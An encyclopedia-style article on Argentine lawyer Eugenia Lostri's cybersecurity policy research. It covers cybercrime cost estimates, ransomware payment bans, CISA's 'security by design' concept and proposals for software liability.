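# Eugenia Lostri on AI and cyber governance

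## Career and ransomware research at CSIS, to 2022

Eugenia Lostri is a lawyer from Argentina who researches cybersecurity policy. Most of her work concerns who bears the losses when technology is insecure, and how law might shift those losses to someone better placed to prevent the damage. She came to this question through research on cybercrime, including ransomware, which is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment.

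According to Lawfare's biography page, *Eugenia Lostri*, she has a law degree from the Universidad Católica Argentina and a master's degree in international law (LLM) from the Fletcher School in the United States. She has worked for Argentina's Secretariat for Strategic Affairs and for the Buenos Aires city office for international and institutional relations. She then became an associate fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an international policy think tank in Washington. She moved from there to become Fellow in Technology Policy and Law at Lawfare, a national security law publication that the Lawfare Institute runs in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. She still held that title in August 2024, when *Eugenia Lostri and Justin Sherman on Security by Design in Practice* (Pell, Lostri and colleagues, 2024) covered her later research. Lawfare's staff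 list did not include her in July 2026.

According to Patja, Anderson and colleagues (2021) in *How Can Congress Take on the Ransomware Problem?*, ransomware gangs usually want cryptocurrency, and paying has been the main way for most companies to get back online. Gangs that once scrambled data have since turned to stealing it, a change Lostri discussed with the head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense in the Lawfare interview *Charl van der Walt on Cyber Extortion*. This matters for policy because good backups let a victim recover scrambled files but do not help once a gang holds a copy and threatens to publish it.

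### The cost of cybercrime

Lostri's first large study at CSIS was *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* (2020), written with Malekos Smith. They estimated that cybercrime cost the world about $945 billion in 2020, a little over 1% of global output. Adding roughly $145 billion of spending on security brought the total past $1 trillion. CSIS presented the study at an online event that December, with funding from McAfee, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in high estimates.

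The $945 billion estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. It came from a model that CSIS had built for three earlier reports. Malekos Smith and Lostri drew on public information about national losses and, in a few cases, on interviews with officials who did not want to be named. It is hard to say how fast the losses grew, because the published starting figures differ. Lewis had put the earlier figure at close to $600 billion in *Economic Impact of Cybercrime*, which implies a rise of about 58% in two years. A chart in the 2020 report gives $522.5 billion for 2018, which implies a rise of about 81%. Malekos Smith and Lostri attribute part of the growth to better reporting.

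The more useful half of the report is a survey of 1,500 decision-makers in seven rich countries about losses that headline figures leave out. On average, an organization's longest interruption in 2019 lasted 18 hours, and it cost about $762,000. Downtime cost engineering departments about $965,000, compared with $89,000 for human resources departments, because engineers' daily work depends on particular files and programs. Fixing an incident after it was discovered took eight people and 19 hours. Of the organizations hit, 92% reported some harm besides financial loss, most often lost working time.

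Malekos Smith and Lostri give inconsistent figures for how many organizations had an incident. They write in one place that only 4% had none and in another that two thirds were victims, while several of their percentages are based on 1,332 affected respondents, or 89%. The most likely explanation is that "two thirds" refers to the 68% who suffered downtime, and that some respondents did not know whether they had had an incident. These inconsistencies don't affect the averages above, but those averages are based on people's estimates of their own losses.

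Only 44% of these organizations had plans both to prevent and to respond to an incident. Of the 951 with some response plan, just 32% thought it completely successful. Lawyers helped write the plan in 18% of cases. The most common reaction to an attack was to buy new security software, even though 38% of victims blamed their users' lack of knowledge. Malekos Smith and Lostri write that organizations like to call the attacks on them "highly sophisticated", even though most struggle with common vulnerabilities and do not follow known good practice.

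Government respondents were less likely than others to name data breaches as their costliest problem, and more likely to name ransomware, phishing (messages or websites that trick people into giving up passwords) or malicious insiders. Malekos Smith and Lostri suspect this is a side effect of the Federal Information Security Management Act, under which US agencies receive a security grade. The act expressly mentions data breaches but not the other three, so an agency that wants a good grade has a reason to classify its problems as something else. The survey can't confirm this, since it covered governments in several countries and the act applies only to American agencies. Still, the suggestion is an early example of the kind of question Lostri went on to ask, about what a rule rewards in practice.

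### Why the market undersupplies security

Almost all the advice in the 2020 report is for the organizations that get attacked: train staff, make plans and turn on basic protections. Two years later, Lostri was asking why those protections were so often missing. For CSIS's *A Shared Responsibility* (2022), she worked with James Lewis and Georgia Wood on two private roundtables between senior US officials and security executives from large companies. HP paid for the work.

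The participants agreed that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, should be standard. Some said products do not come with it switched on because customers do not ask for it, so companies gain little by adding it. "The market has not driven security," one said. Lostri, Lewis and Wood proposed that the government use its own purchases to create the missing demand. They put the federal cybersecurity market for 2022 at between $14.4 billion and $20 billion, enough that a supplier who wants a share of it might improve the security of what it sells to all its customers.

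They also wanted a common standard of care, an agreed level of caution that the law could expect from companies. Parts of such a standard already existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, publishes a voluntary cybersecurity framework, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun to use it to judge whether companies behaved properly. In its case against the hotel group Wyndham, the FTC alleged that poor incident response had exposed more than 619,000 payment card numbers and led to $10.6 million in fraud. A voluntary framework can therefore acquire legal force indirectly. Lostri and her co-authors thought it better to state openly what good security looks like, make some of it mandatory and use incentives for the rest. Her later work at Lawfare went further, toward shifting responsibility from users to software makers.

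Insurance had not achieved the same result without regulation, even though insurers can charge careless clients more. The 2020 report cites a figure that only 28.4% of cyber insurance claims in 2017 led to a payment, with an average payout of $188,525. The drug company Merck put its losses from NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, at $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the Russian military was behind the attack and the policy excluded acts of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, but by then Lloyd's Market Association had drafted new exclusions for cyber operations. A company that can't tell whether its insurer will pay has less reason to buy a policy, and insurers then lose their influence over how it behaves.

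The executives, in turn, complained that the government was too hostile to victims. They mentioned FTC letters threatening legal action while companies were still dealing with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. The CSIS authors suggested a response model like the one the Federal Emergency Management Agency uses after natural disasters, which would provide victims with people, money and tools. Executives have an obvious interest in receiving help rather than penalties, and the roundtables don't show how widely their view is shared beyond large companies. But the authors also wrote that voluntary action alone is not enough, and they warned that companies might neglect their own defenses if federally funded staff were always available.

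### What a victim has to decide

*Hard Choices in a Ransomware Attack*, a September 2022 report by Lostri's colleagues Harding and Ghoorhoo, is the closest CSIS came to describing an attack from the victim's point of view. Lostri did not co-write it. Harding and Ghoorhoo argue that policymakers have been trying to change victims' incentives without knowing what an attack is like, and so are "searching with incomplete information" for the right mix of rewards and penalties. Attacks and ransom demands had risen steeply since 2018, and the law had not kept up. Microsoft funded the report.

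Harding and Ghoorhoo follow two invented victims, a publicly traded car rental company and a small water utility. They based the details on real victims' experiences, interviews with security professionals and published accounts. Mitchell (2022), in *CSIS report examines 'hard choices' faced by ransomware victims, policy options*, lists the questions in order. The victim must first decide whom to call, then consider what its insurance policy covers and what state its backups are in. After that it brings in investigators, works out what to tell the public, and starts on what the report calls "the long recovery".

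Lostri's survey data from 2020 suggest that most organizations would do badly at several of these points. As noted above, insurance often did not pay, and only 26% of organizations told their clients or customers about their worst incident. Recovery can also take a long time. Ransomware hit the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, and the company did not announce a return to normal operations until that November. Press reports put the cost at around $71 million. As Harding and Ghoorhoo also conclude, how well a victim copes depends mostly on decisions it made before the ransom note arrived.

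Harding and Ghoorhoo therefore recommend building on a 2022 US law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises on cyber defense and is not mainly a regulator. They would review the law after a year, fix its flaws and then extend it to all victims. They also propose tax credits for better security and for sharing details of an attack, and accept that some fraud would result. Instead of a ban on ransom payments, they suggest that Congress consider a penalty of 10% of the ransom, phased in over several years, with the proceeds going to CISA's education and support programs.

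A 10% penalty would not change many companies' decisions during a crisis. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 million if it stays offline and the gang wants $2 million. With the penalty, paying costs $2.2 million, which is still much cheaper than staying offline. The penalty matters only where the two sums are already close, or where it leads a company to spend more on backups beforehand. But it reliably raises money for support, and it still lets a victim pay if it would otherwise go out of business.

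### Whether to ban ransom payments

A ban on ransom payments goes further. The argument for it is that paying a ransom harms other people, because the money funds the gang's next attack. A payment can make sense for the company that makes it and still be bad for society as a whole, which is a common reason to pass a law. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, argues in CyberScoop's *Allan Liska on why it's time to ban ransomware payments* that such a law is long overdue. Victims had paid more than $1 billion in the previous year.

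Liska's case is stronger because the alternatives are weak. Fixler and Shrestha (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, think sanctions and policing are unlikely to reverse the trend while Russia gives gangs a safe haven. They propose a formal US list of "state sponsors of cybercrime", modeled on the existing list for terrorism. But if the police can't reach the gangs, the gangs' income is one of the few things a government can still target.

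But some victims have no other way to survive. The security researcher Matt Tait, quoted in a Lawfare article on the ban debate, points to hospitals and charities that pay to get back to work because losing their data would be catastrophic. Tait also thinks that secret payments exceed disclosed ones "by a huge margin", which seems the harder problem for a ban. If most payments are already hidden, a law against them would be difficult to enforce, and it would give victims that have paid a strong reason to hide the whole attack. Investigators would then lose the reports that Harding and Ghoorhoo want to collect.

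Lawfare's *The Shadowy World of Ransomware with Professor Anja Shortland* (2026), an episode about Shortland's history of the trade, puts the cost of ransomware to the world economy at $75 billion a year. The roughly $1 billion in ransoms is small by comparison, though the years and methods differ. Most of the damage is lost work and slow recovery, the kind Malekos Smith and Lostri counted in 2020. A ban would prevent nearly all of this damage if it drove gangs out of business, but would add to it if it failed, because victims would be offline for longer.

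In July 2025 the British government announced that it would forbid public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to pay ransoms, and would require other businesses to notify it before paying. Since May 2025, Australia has required all but small businesses to report ransom payments. The British government hopes that gangs won't attack organizations that aren't allowed to pay. That may be true of gangs that choose their targets carefully, but Malekos Smith and Lostri found that many of the costliest attacks on health care were indiscriminate. No payment rule would have diverted the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, which led Britain's health service to cancel more than 19,000 appointments and cost it an estimated £92 million.

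Support for victims has grown too. In March 2023 CISA started two early-warning schemes, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2024) lists among that year's milestones. One warns organizations about vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs exploit, and the other alerts them when an attack seems to be under way but the gang has not yet locked anything. Australia places government experts inside companies during an incident, according to Digital Watch's summary of a June 2025 panel, *Day 0 Event #258 Nowhere to Hide Accountability to Fight Global Ransomware*. This comes close to the disaster-relief model that Lostri and her co-authors proposed in 2022. It also makes a ban on ransom payments easier to defend, since a state that forbids victims to pay has some duty to help them in another way.

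Attackers have still adapted quickly. The CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) describes a threat that is still growing despite years of police operations and free recovery tools. RansomHub, a gang that emerged in 2024, posted 531 victims on its leak site that year and overtook the established gangs. Half of the ten most active groups at the end of the year had not existed at its start. This turnover makes breaking up gangs one at a time look less promising, but it is weaker evidence against cutting off payments, because new gangs need the money as much as old ones.

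## What "security by design" means: the 2024 study

In March 2023 the Biden administration took up the problem Lostri had studied at CSIS, that the market gives software makers little reason to sell secure products. Its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* argued that users carried too much of the burden, and that one person's "errant click on a suspicious link" should not have consequences for national security. The administration wanted to move responsibility to the companies best able to reduce the risk, partly by making them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions.

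Liability would need a law from Congress, and in the meantime CISA tried persuasion. In April 2023, its white paper *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* urged software makers to practice "security by design", which means building security into a product and the process that makes it instead of adding it after release. The National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries also signed the paper. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, compared today's software to cars before seat belts. In 2007 the research organization MITRE named 13 software defects it considered "unforgivable", and ten of them were still on its 2024 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses.

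Lostri thinks the two efforts belong together. She told Pell and colleagues that following security by design principles should help create "a positive presumption against software liability". But that only works if a court can tell which companies follow the principles, so someone first has to define "security by design".

Lawfare started a research project on security by design in August 2023. Wittes and Rosenzweig (2023), in *Announcing a New Lawfare Project on 'Security by Design'*, pointed out that people accept monthly software fixes from Microsoft as normal but wouldn't tolerate the same from a dishwasher. They wanted to know whether security by design had a useful working definition, whether anyone could measure it, and how to turn it into standards and encourage or impose them. Lostri took on the question of definition with Justin Sherman, who runs the research firm Global Cyber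 Strategies.

### How the study worked

In *"Security by Design" in Practice*, Lostri and Sherman (2024) asked how far industry and government agree on what "security by design" means. They asked the same about "security by default", CISA's companion term for products that resist common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge.

Hardy, Lostri and Sherman began with a literature review, which they published separately as an annotated list, *Security by Design* (2024). It runs from a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers to CISA's guidance of late 2023. According to the list, most companies find it easier to run one development process than two, which is a reason to expect government purchasing to work as Lostri had proposed at CSIS.

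Lostri and Sherman then conducted interviews, all before May 2024. They spoke to experts at Google, Microsoft, CISA, the security company CrowdStrike and Schneider Electric, which they included for its knowledge of industrial systems. They also interviewed an open-source software organization, which took part only on condition of anonymity. Apple declined to take part. They asked similar but not identical questions in each interview. Lostri said on the podcast that they had started out skeptical, thinking it "highly unlikely" that everyone meant the same thing, which makes the agreement they found a little more believable.

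### Two terms that overlap

Easterly and a CISA colleague, Eric Goldstein, defined both terms in a magazine article in February 2023. The wording changed in the April white paper, and the agencies updated their guidance again in October.

| | "Secure by design" | "Secure by default" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Makers design, build, test and maintain a product so that it has far fewer exploitable flaws before it goes on sale | Products have "strong security features" when the customer buys them, at no extra cost |
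| April 2023 | Products "built in a way that reasonably protects" against attackers reaching devices, data and connected infrastructure | Products "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge" |
| October 2023 | Same definition, but the term now covers both ideas | Nearly the same definition, plus a statement that this is "a form of secure by design" |

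Interviewees outside CISA saw little difference between security by design and security by default. If a product is sold with strong security features, somebody must have designed them in. One interviewee wondered whether "default" referred to the settings a user first sees, such as encryption that is already on in a messaging app. But choosing that setting is a design decision too. Lostri and Sherman couldn't find a clear difference either, and suggested keeping the term "security by design". Sherman was blunter on the podcast and wanted to "just ditch this default concept".

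They are right that the definitions overlap, but the practical advice in CISA's white paper separates design from default more clearly. The design list covers what the maker does while writing the software, such as reviewing code and choosing safer programming languages. The default list covers what the customer receives: no shared factory passwords, multi-factor authentication that administrators have to opt out of, and activity logs at no extra charge. A product can do well on one list and badly on the other, for example if carefully written software arrives with the password "admin".

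Price is perhaps the clearest difference between the two terms, but an error in the paper obscures it. Lostri and Sherman first quote CISA's words "without additional charge" correctly, but write "without additional change" when comparing the terms.

Lostri and Sherman also work from the April wording. The October update, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design* reproduces, makes security by default a part of security by design. The software company Red Hat had already listed it as one of ten security by design principles in February 2023. So ten months before Lostri and Sherman published, official guidance had already addressed some of the confusion they report. The October update also extends the guidance to makers of AI systems.

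The second term is worth keeping because outsiders can check defaults. A buyer can see whether a product comes with a shared password but usually can't see how the developers wrote the code. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, launched in May 2024, relies on this. Several of its seven goals concern what reaches the customer, including multi-factor authentication, default passwords and logs that show evidence of an intrusion. The other goals are for companies to reduce whole classes of vulnerability, make fixes easier to install, let outsiders report flaws safely, and publish fuller records of the flaws they find.

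The pledge had 68 signatories at its launch and later more than 250, but it is weak. It has no legal force, and CISA neither enforces it nor checks whether companies keep to it. CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that officials would not remove companies that fell behind. Lostri and Sherman point out that the pledge also leaves out consumer products and internet-connected devices, even though billions of such devices are in use.

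CISA was still arguing for shifting the burden to software makers in September 2026, according to Zorz (2026) in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*. But the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. Two former leaders of CISA's Secure by Design campaign, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have since started a software safety organization, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*.

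### Agreement in principle, variety in practice

The interviewees broadly agreed on what security by design is. They described it as processes and principles more than any particular technology, and they thought it should involve a company's lawyers and policy staff as well as its engineers. Several pointed to the Secure Software Development Framework, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

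The companies' experts gave different answers when asked how they put security by design into practice. Microsoft pointed to its Security Development Lifecycle, an in-house framework for writing secure software. Google's experts mentioned teams that attack the company's own products, and "fuzzing", or feeding a program random or bad data to see whether it breaks. CrowdStrike's experts wanted more attention to attackers who log in with stolen but valid credentials. Methods also vary with the customer, since large businesses and governments can ask for custom security requirements, while consumers have to accept the product as sold.

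Some interviewees worried that the word "design" might lead a company to concentrate on the design stage and neglect updates, or forget to plan for when it stops supporting a product. Lostri and Sherman take this concern seriously in the paper, but Sherman said on the podcast that many of the same experts found it "nitpicky", because so many organizations know so little about security that any attention would help.

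The interviewees do seem to agree that companies should build security into their processes, but hardly anyone would oppose that. Their answers differ on which processes, which a judge would need to know to decide whether a company had done enough.

### One example, step by step

Several companies, in separate interviews, described nearly the same way of preventing memory errors. A program sets aside a certain amount of the computer's memory for each item of data. In older languages such as C, the programmer has to make sure the program stays within that space. If a carelessly written program has room for a name of 20 characters and an attacker sends 200, it may write the other 180 over whatever is stored next to the name. The attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java automatically prevent most such mistakes.

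A company that wants its developers to use these languages starts by sorting the languages they already use into safe and unsafe. Its security staff need engineers' help with the sorting, since some teams may depend on an unsafe language every day. The company then writes a policy and builds it into the program developers use to write code, which offers safe languages when it opens and blocks unsafe ones. A developer who needs a blocked language has to apply for approval.

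Suppose the company has 1,000 developers who each start ten new files a week. If it only told them to use safe languages, it would depend on 10,000 correct decisions a week, many of them made in a hurry. With the default, a developer who forgets the policy still writes in a safe language, and if 1% of the files need an unsafe one, somebody has only 100 requests a week to review. Google's interviewees called a property that must always hold an "invariant", and recommended designing developers' tools so that nobody can break it. The same approach works for web page templates with built-in protections.

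Making memory-safe languages the default for new code leaves old code unchanged, and a large company may have years' worth of it. CISA officials said that for a company that can afford only one measure, memory-safe languages may be a more expensive place to start than secure database settings. The example is also itself a default, though for the company's developers rather than its customers, which probably made the terminology more confusing.

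### Why companies don't do it already

Most interviewees agreed that customers demand little security, much as executives had told Lostri at CSIS two years earlier. The biggest obstacle interviewees named was the rush to market. Software companies like to release a "minimum viable product" with just enough features to attract early customers, and they can release it sooner if they add security afterward. Some interviewees described security as a "tax" on development that grows with the organization.

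Security also competes with other things customers want, such as ease of use and compatibility with older software. Lostri gives the example of multi-factor authentication, which annoys people because they have to type in yet another number. Engineers often start work with little security training, and companies that sell unsafe products face little or no penalty from the market or regulators.

The interviewee from Schneider Electric thought training was the most effective remedy. Training would help engineers prevent flaws, but it wouldn't change what their managers reward. Engineers would still need time to do the work, and a company racing to launch has little reason to provide it. The paper's evidence suggests that penalties and customer demand would be more effective.

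Interviewees from Google and CISA disagreed about how much security depends on a company's size. Google's experts said that most companies can't afford to build secure infrastructure. They thought large companies should carry most of the burden and "have no excuse not to be on the bleeding edge". CISA's officials doubted that size matters so much, because a small company can still take plenty of cheap steps.

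Both can be right, because they are talking about different measures. Removing a shared password costs little, but rebuilding a development system costs a lot. In their October 2023 guidance, CISA and its partners acknowledge that smaller makers may struggle with many of the suggestions, so the official position is closer to Google's than it appears from the interviews. Google's experts are not neutral on this point, because Google sells cloud services to companies that would rather not build their own infrastructure. Small companies are also customers, and a later article on Lawfare's *Security by Design* page argues that guiding small businesses toward safer settings matters more than eliminating vulnerabilities. That is another reason to keep "security by default".

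### The Microsoft intrusion

Lostri and Sherman had to keep adding to the paper as new events made it out of date. The most important addition was a report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board on an attack on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

Lostri said on the podcast that in May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of several organizations and hundreds of people. Investigators linked the group to Chinese espionage. Its victims included the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and systems let in anyone whose login is signed with such a key. Combined with another flaw in how Microsoft checked logins, the key gave them access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft could not say publicly how they had obtained it.

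The board found a "cascade of errors" that Microsoft could have avoided. It called the company's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Microsoft disputed this, but its chief executive and head of personnel told employees in leaked memos to put security first, and its president told a House committee that the company should have done better. Microsoft also began to tie bonuses to security.

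Lostri uses the case to argue that security by design isn't only a technical matter, and that "you can't just like tech away the problem". The case supports her. A memory-safe language doesn't protect a signing key from theft. Microsoft already had a well-known process for secure development, which its expert cited in the interview, but the board criticized how little weight the company gave to security in its decisions.

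This also complicates the study's main finding. If security by design is mostly about having the right processes, Microsoft would have seemed a good example. Those processes may be necessary, but an outsider can't infer from them that a product is secure.

Microsoft's response included a Secure Future Initiative, which lists "secure by design" and "secure by default" as separate principles, although its own experts had been mildly skeptical of the distinction. Lostri still doubted that "secure by default" added much, but she conceded that companies were adopting the term and that it was entering common use.

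### How much weight the study can bear

Six organizations are enough to show that people use the term in similar ways, but too few to show what the software industry does. Two of the six are among the world's largest software vendors, and a third is the agency that promotes the term. None is a small software company, so no small company took part in the disagreement over what small companies can afford. The study also focuses on US companies and organizations and leaves out hardware.

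The companies were also describing themselves, and the Microsoft case shows how far what a vendor's experts believe about its processes can be from what an investigation finds. The vendors may also have had an interest in their answers. If following a good process protects a company from lawsuits, a definition based on process favors companies that already have one. A company that charges extra for security features also has a reason to dislike a definition that rules this out. Nothing in the paper suggests that interviewees answered in bad faith, but evidence from customers or product tests would have been a useful check.

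Google also paid for the start of the project. Wittes and Rosenzweig disclosed this at the launch in 2023 and wrote that Google had no editorial control. Two 2025 reviews of the project by Ghaffari-Tabrizi, Sherman and Rosenzweig, *The Security by Design Project* (June) and *Security by Design in Perspective* (September), also have an editor's note about Google's financial support. Ghaffari-Tabrizi works on government policy at Google. The 2024 paper has no such note, although its first footnote cites the launch announcement. It should have had one, because Google is one of the companies it studies, and the only security failure it examines at length is that of a competitor, Microsoft. However, the criticism of Microsoft comes from a government board, so the funding gives little reason to doubt it.

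### What remained open

Lostri and Sherman ended with six questions:

1. How will the concept change as CISA publishes more guidance, other countries regulate and review boards investigate more attacks?
2. Are "security by design" and "security by default" distinct enough for CISA to keep both?
3. If a company spreads the same security practices across all its teams, can it still change them quickly when threats change?
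4. How should open-source communities apply the idea, and does it suit them at all?
5. Are the principles substantial enough to become standards that legislators, regulators or courts could apply?
6. Will other countries adopt the concept in a form that matches CISA's?

The October 2023 guidance mostly answers the second question. The fifth question matters most for Lostri's larger argument, because a court can't easily punish a company for not meeting a principle that nobody has turned into a standard. In September 2025, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues still listed international standards and the best choice of incentives among the project's open questions.

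## Software liability and its use as a model for AI

Lostri's idea that security by design could create a presumption against liability assumes a liability law that Congress has not passed. Without one, companies have little need for the presumption, because a software company in the United States rarely has to pay when a flaw in its product lets an attacker in. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2023), in *Shields Up For Software*, explain that under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, courts generally refuse compensation for financial losses that come without injury or physical damage. Software contracts also let companies disclaim responsibility and stop customers from suing. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, calls the result "(near-)immunity".

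### How a presumption would work

Lostri's idea needs two legal tools, a standard of care and a safe harbor. A company is negligent if it falls below the standard of care, which Lostri and her CSIS co-authors had called for. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows specified practices. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, compare the standard of care to the one for doctors, who are not liable for every bad outcome. A software company can likewise do everything right and still be hacked by a foreign intelligence service.

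With only a standard of care, each lawsuit becomes an expensive argument between experts about what a reasonable developer would have done. A safe harbor shortens the argument because the company can show that it followed a list of practices. Ohio took this approach to data breach lawsuits in 2018, relying mainly on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Choi in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*.

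Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to make the company immune or to presume that it is not liable and let the victim prove otherwise. Lostri's word "presumption" suggests the second, weaker protection. A customer might then still win against a company that practiced security by design by showing, for example, that the company had ignored warnings about a particular flaw.

Deciding what goes on the list is harder. The Stanford policy adviser Jim Dempsey thinks CISA's security by design guidance is too general to decide a lawsuit. In the podcast *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), he cited its advice to "convene routine meetings with company executive leadership". A company could hold all those meetings and still sell a product with a shared password. If he is right, Lostri's presumption would protect some careless companies until somebody writes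 more precise rules, which she and Sherman did not provide in their 2024 study.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Dempsey tried to fill that gap in *Standards for Software Liability*, a January 2024 paper for Lawfare's project. He wants a federal law that would let users of insecure software, mainly businesses, sue its developer despite the disclaimers. He thinks software security is too urgent to wait for judges to work out a standard case by case, which took decades with cars.

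His proposal begins with a floor, a list of flaws that no product should have. CISA would choose them, after public consultation, from the 934 common weaknesses that MITRE had cataloged. If an attacker exploited one of them, the developer would be liable almost automatically, however carefully it had worked. For other flaws, courts would decide, as they already do for cars and toasters, whether the maker passed up a reasonable alternative design and so left the product unreasonably dangerous. But a developer that had followed robust coding practices would have a safe harbor from liability for unlisted flaws that are hard to detect. Those practices might include fuzzing, automated code analysis and tracking components written by others.

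Dempsey therefore bases the floor on the product and the safe harbor on the process. He doesn't trust process for the floor because existing frameworks let developers define their own risks, so a developer that underestimates them can justify weak protections. He would also allow lawsuits only after someone has exploited a flaw and caused actual damage, because he fears that people would otherwise search for harmless flaws to sue over.

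Suppose a factory buys a controller, and every unit comes with the same password, which the customer can't change. An attacker finds the password online and stops the production line, which costs the factory $2 million. Today the factory would probably bear that loss. Under Dempsey's proposal, it could recover the loss by proving only that the attacker got in with the password and what the stoppage cost. The maker couldn't defend itself with records of staff training or security reviews.

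Now suppose the factory loses the same $2 million through a file-transfer program. The program checks a digital certificate, a kind of electronic ID, whenever another computer connects. But when a dropped connection resumes, the program doesn't check whether the certificate has expired, so an attacker with an expired one gets in. Assume CISA left this error off the floor list because testing often misses it. The court would ask about alternative designs, and one is obvious in hindsight, since a single extra check would have stopped the attack. The case would then depend on whether the developer qualifies for the safe harbor. If it followed the required practices, it pays nothing and the factory bears the loss, even though the factory did nothing wrong either.

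Almost any flaw looks easy to avoid once somebody has found it, so the outcome of many cases like the file-transfer one would depend on how strict the safe harbor is. Bambauer and Teplinsky warn that developers may do only what it requires, and that large companies might lobby for costly requirements that keep smaller rivals out of the market.

Like Dempsey's, their proposal imposes automatic liability for the worst practices and grants immunity for the best, but its immunity is narrower, covering only the parts of a product that comply. The developer of the file-transfer program could therefore be immune from liability for its encryption but still liable for its certificate checks.

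### Objections to software liability

Many critics dislike relying on the word "reasonable". A developer that can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable may overspend on precautions, or may do too little and hope to escape liability. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so other companies learn little from a trial. Dempsey's floor avoids this problem for the flaws on the list, but only if developers can reliably avoid those flaws.

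Steve Lipner, who created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle and now runs SAFECode, an industry nonprofit, doubts that they can. In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) accepts that a company can decide not to use fixed passwords. But Dempsey also wants the floor to cover buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that languages such as Rust prevent. Programmers make these mistakes without noticing, and even the best tools miss some. Memory errors account for around 70% of reported vulnerabilities in major products, so excluding them would leave out most of the problem, but including them would expose almost every large vendor to liability.

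In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) improves on his original list by asking whether the developer could have used an available technique that eliminates the whole class of flaw. Google included 1.5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, in Android 13 and had no memory-safety problems in them. A company starting a new product in an unsafe language would need a good explanation. But Google also has hundreds of millions of lines of older, unsafe code, and researchers at Google and Apple think a full rewrite is impractical. It would make sense to include memory errors in the floor for new products first. Bambauer and Teplinsky suggest a three-year delay for old code, with up to two more years in cases of hardship, which looks short for code on Google's scale.

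The safe harbor is also hard to write. Lipner points out that general guidance leaves too much open, while detailed guidance soon goes out of date. Microsoft's 2011 guide runs to 168 pages and lists 32 memory errors that developers must fix, but the list is specific to a programming tool from 2008. The government could instead approve each company's own process, but it would need enough people qualified to judge them. It abandoned an earlier attempt at such a scheme partly because it doubted it could find them. Half of Dempsey's proposal depends on a document that has not been written yet, since he agrees that no existing framework is precise enough.

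Even a clear standard wouldn't limit how much a company has to pay. In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) uses the example of CrowdStrike, whose faulty update reached millions of devices and grounded flights. The damage from a single mistake like this can exceed a company's annual revenue within hours, and much of it falls on people who never bought the software. CrowdStrike has about 20% of its market, so bankrupting it could leave many customers less secure.

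A cap on damages is difficult to design. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed capping them at 15% of a developer's annual revenue. If that limit applies to each victim separately, 425 large corporate customers could together claim 6,375% of revenue. If it applies to all victims together, the first to win in court could take the full amount, so every victim has a reason to sue immediately. Musser suggests letting the developer move all claims into one class action, where a court would divide a fixed share of the developer's annual profits among the victims. This would prevent bankruptcy and the race to court, but victims of the largest failures would recover the smallest share of their losses.

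More broadly, Lipner thinks tort law is the wrong tool. He expects an "avalanche" of lawsuits that would make companies spend money on lawyers and expert witnesses instead of better software. R Street's *Software liability* includes the related worry that people would exploit an ambiguous law for money and go after good companies as well as bad ones.

Lipner would rather build on a 2021 executive order under which companies that sell software to the government must attest that they follow secure practices. A company that lies can face penalties, and officials could audit suspicious cases. He would also make companies publish their processes in detail so customers can compare them.

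Lipner is probably right that liability would cost companies a lot in legal fees. But his alternative would not compensate the factory for its $2 million loss, and compensating victims is one of the two usual aims of liability, along with improving incentives. Dempsey also thinks the attestations are weak, since the form requires encryption only "to the extent practicable". The attestations work only while the government wants to enforce them.

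### What became of the plan

The Biden administration left office without a liability law. Dempsey told Dark Reading's *Software Security* that its officials saw liability as "a 10-year issue". In February 2025 he made a conservative case for the idea, though he wrote that one could normally assume it was dead under Donald Trump.

Dempsey argued that the United States was spending $5 billion to remove Chinese-made switches from its telephone networks, which would be a waste if Chinese hackers could get in through flaws in Western products. Insecure software also costs the government money as a customer. He replied to the usual complaint that regulation slows innovation by saying that software companies were failing to innovate in security, since 21 of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list had also been on the 2023 list. As a first step, he wanted the government to hold its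 own suppliers liable for well-known, avoidable flaws.

The administration instead loosened the rules for suppliers. A June 2025 executive order dropped Biden's plan to make them submit evidence for their attestations, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let agencies decide whether to require attestations at all. CISA's campaign continued but still relied on persuasion. The United States has therefore adopted neither Dempsey's system nor the stronger version of attestation that Lipner wanted.

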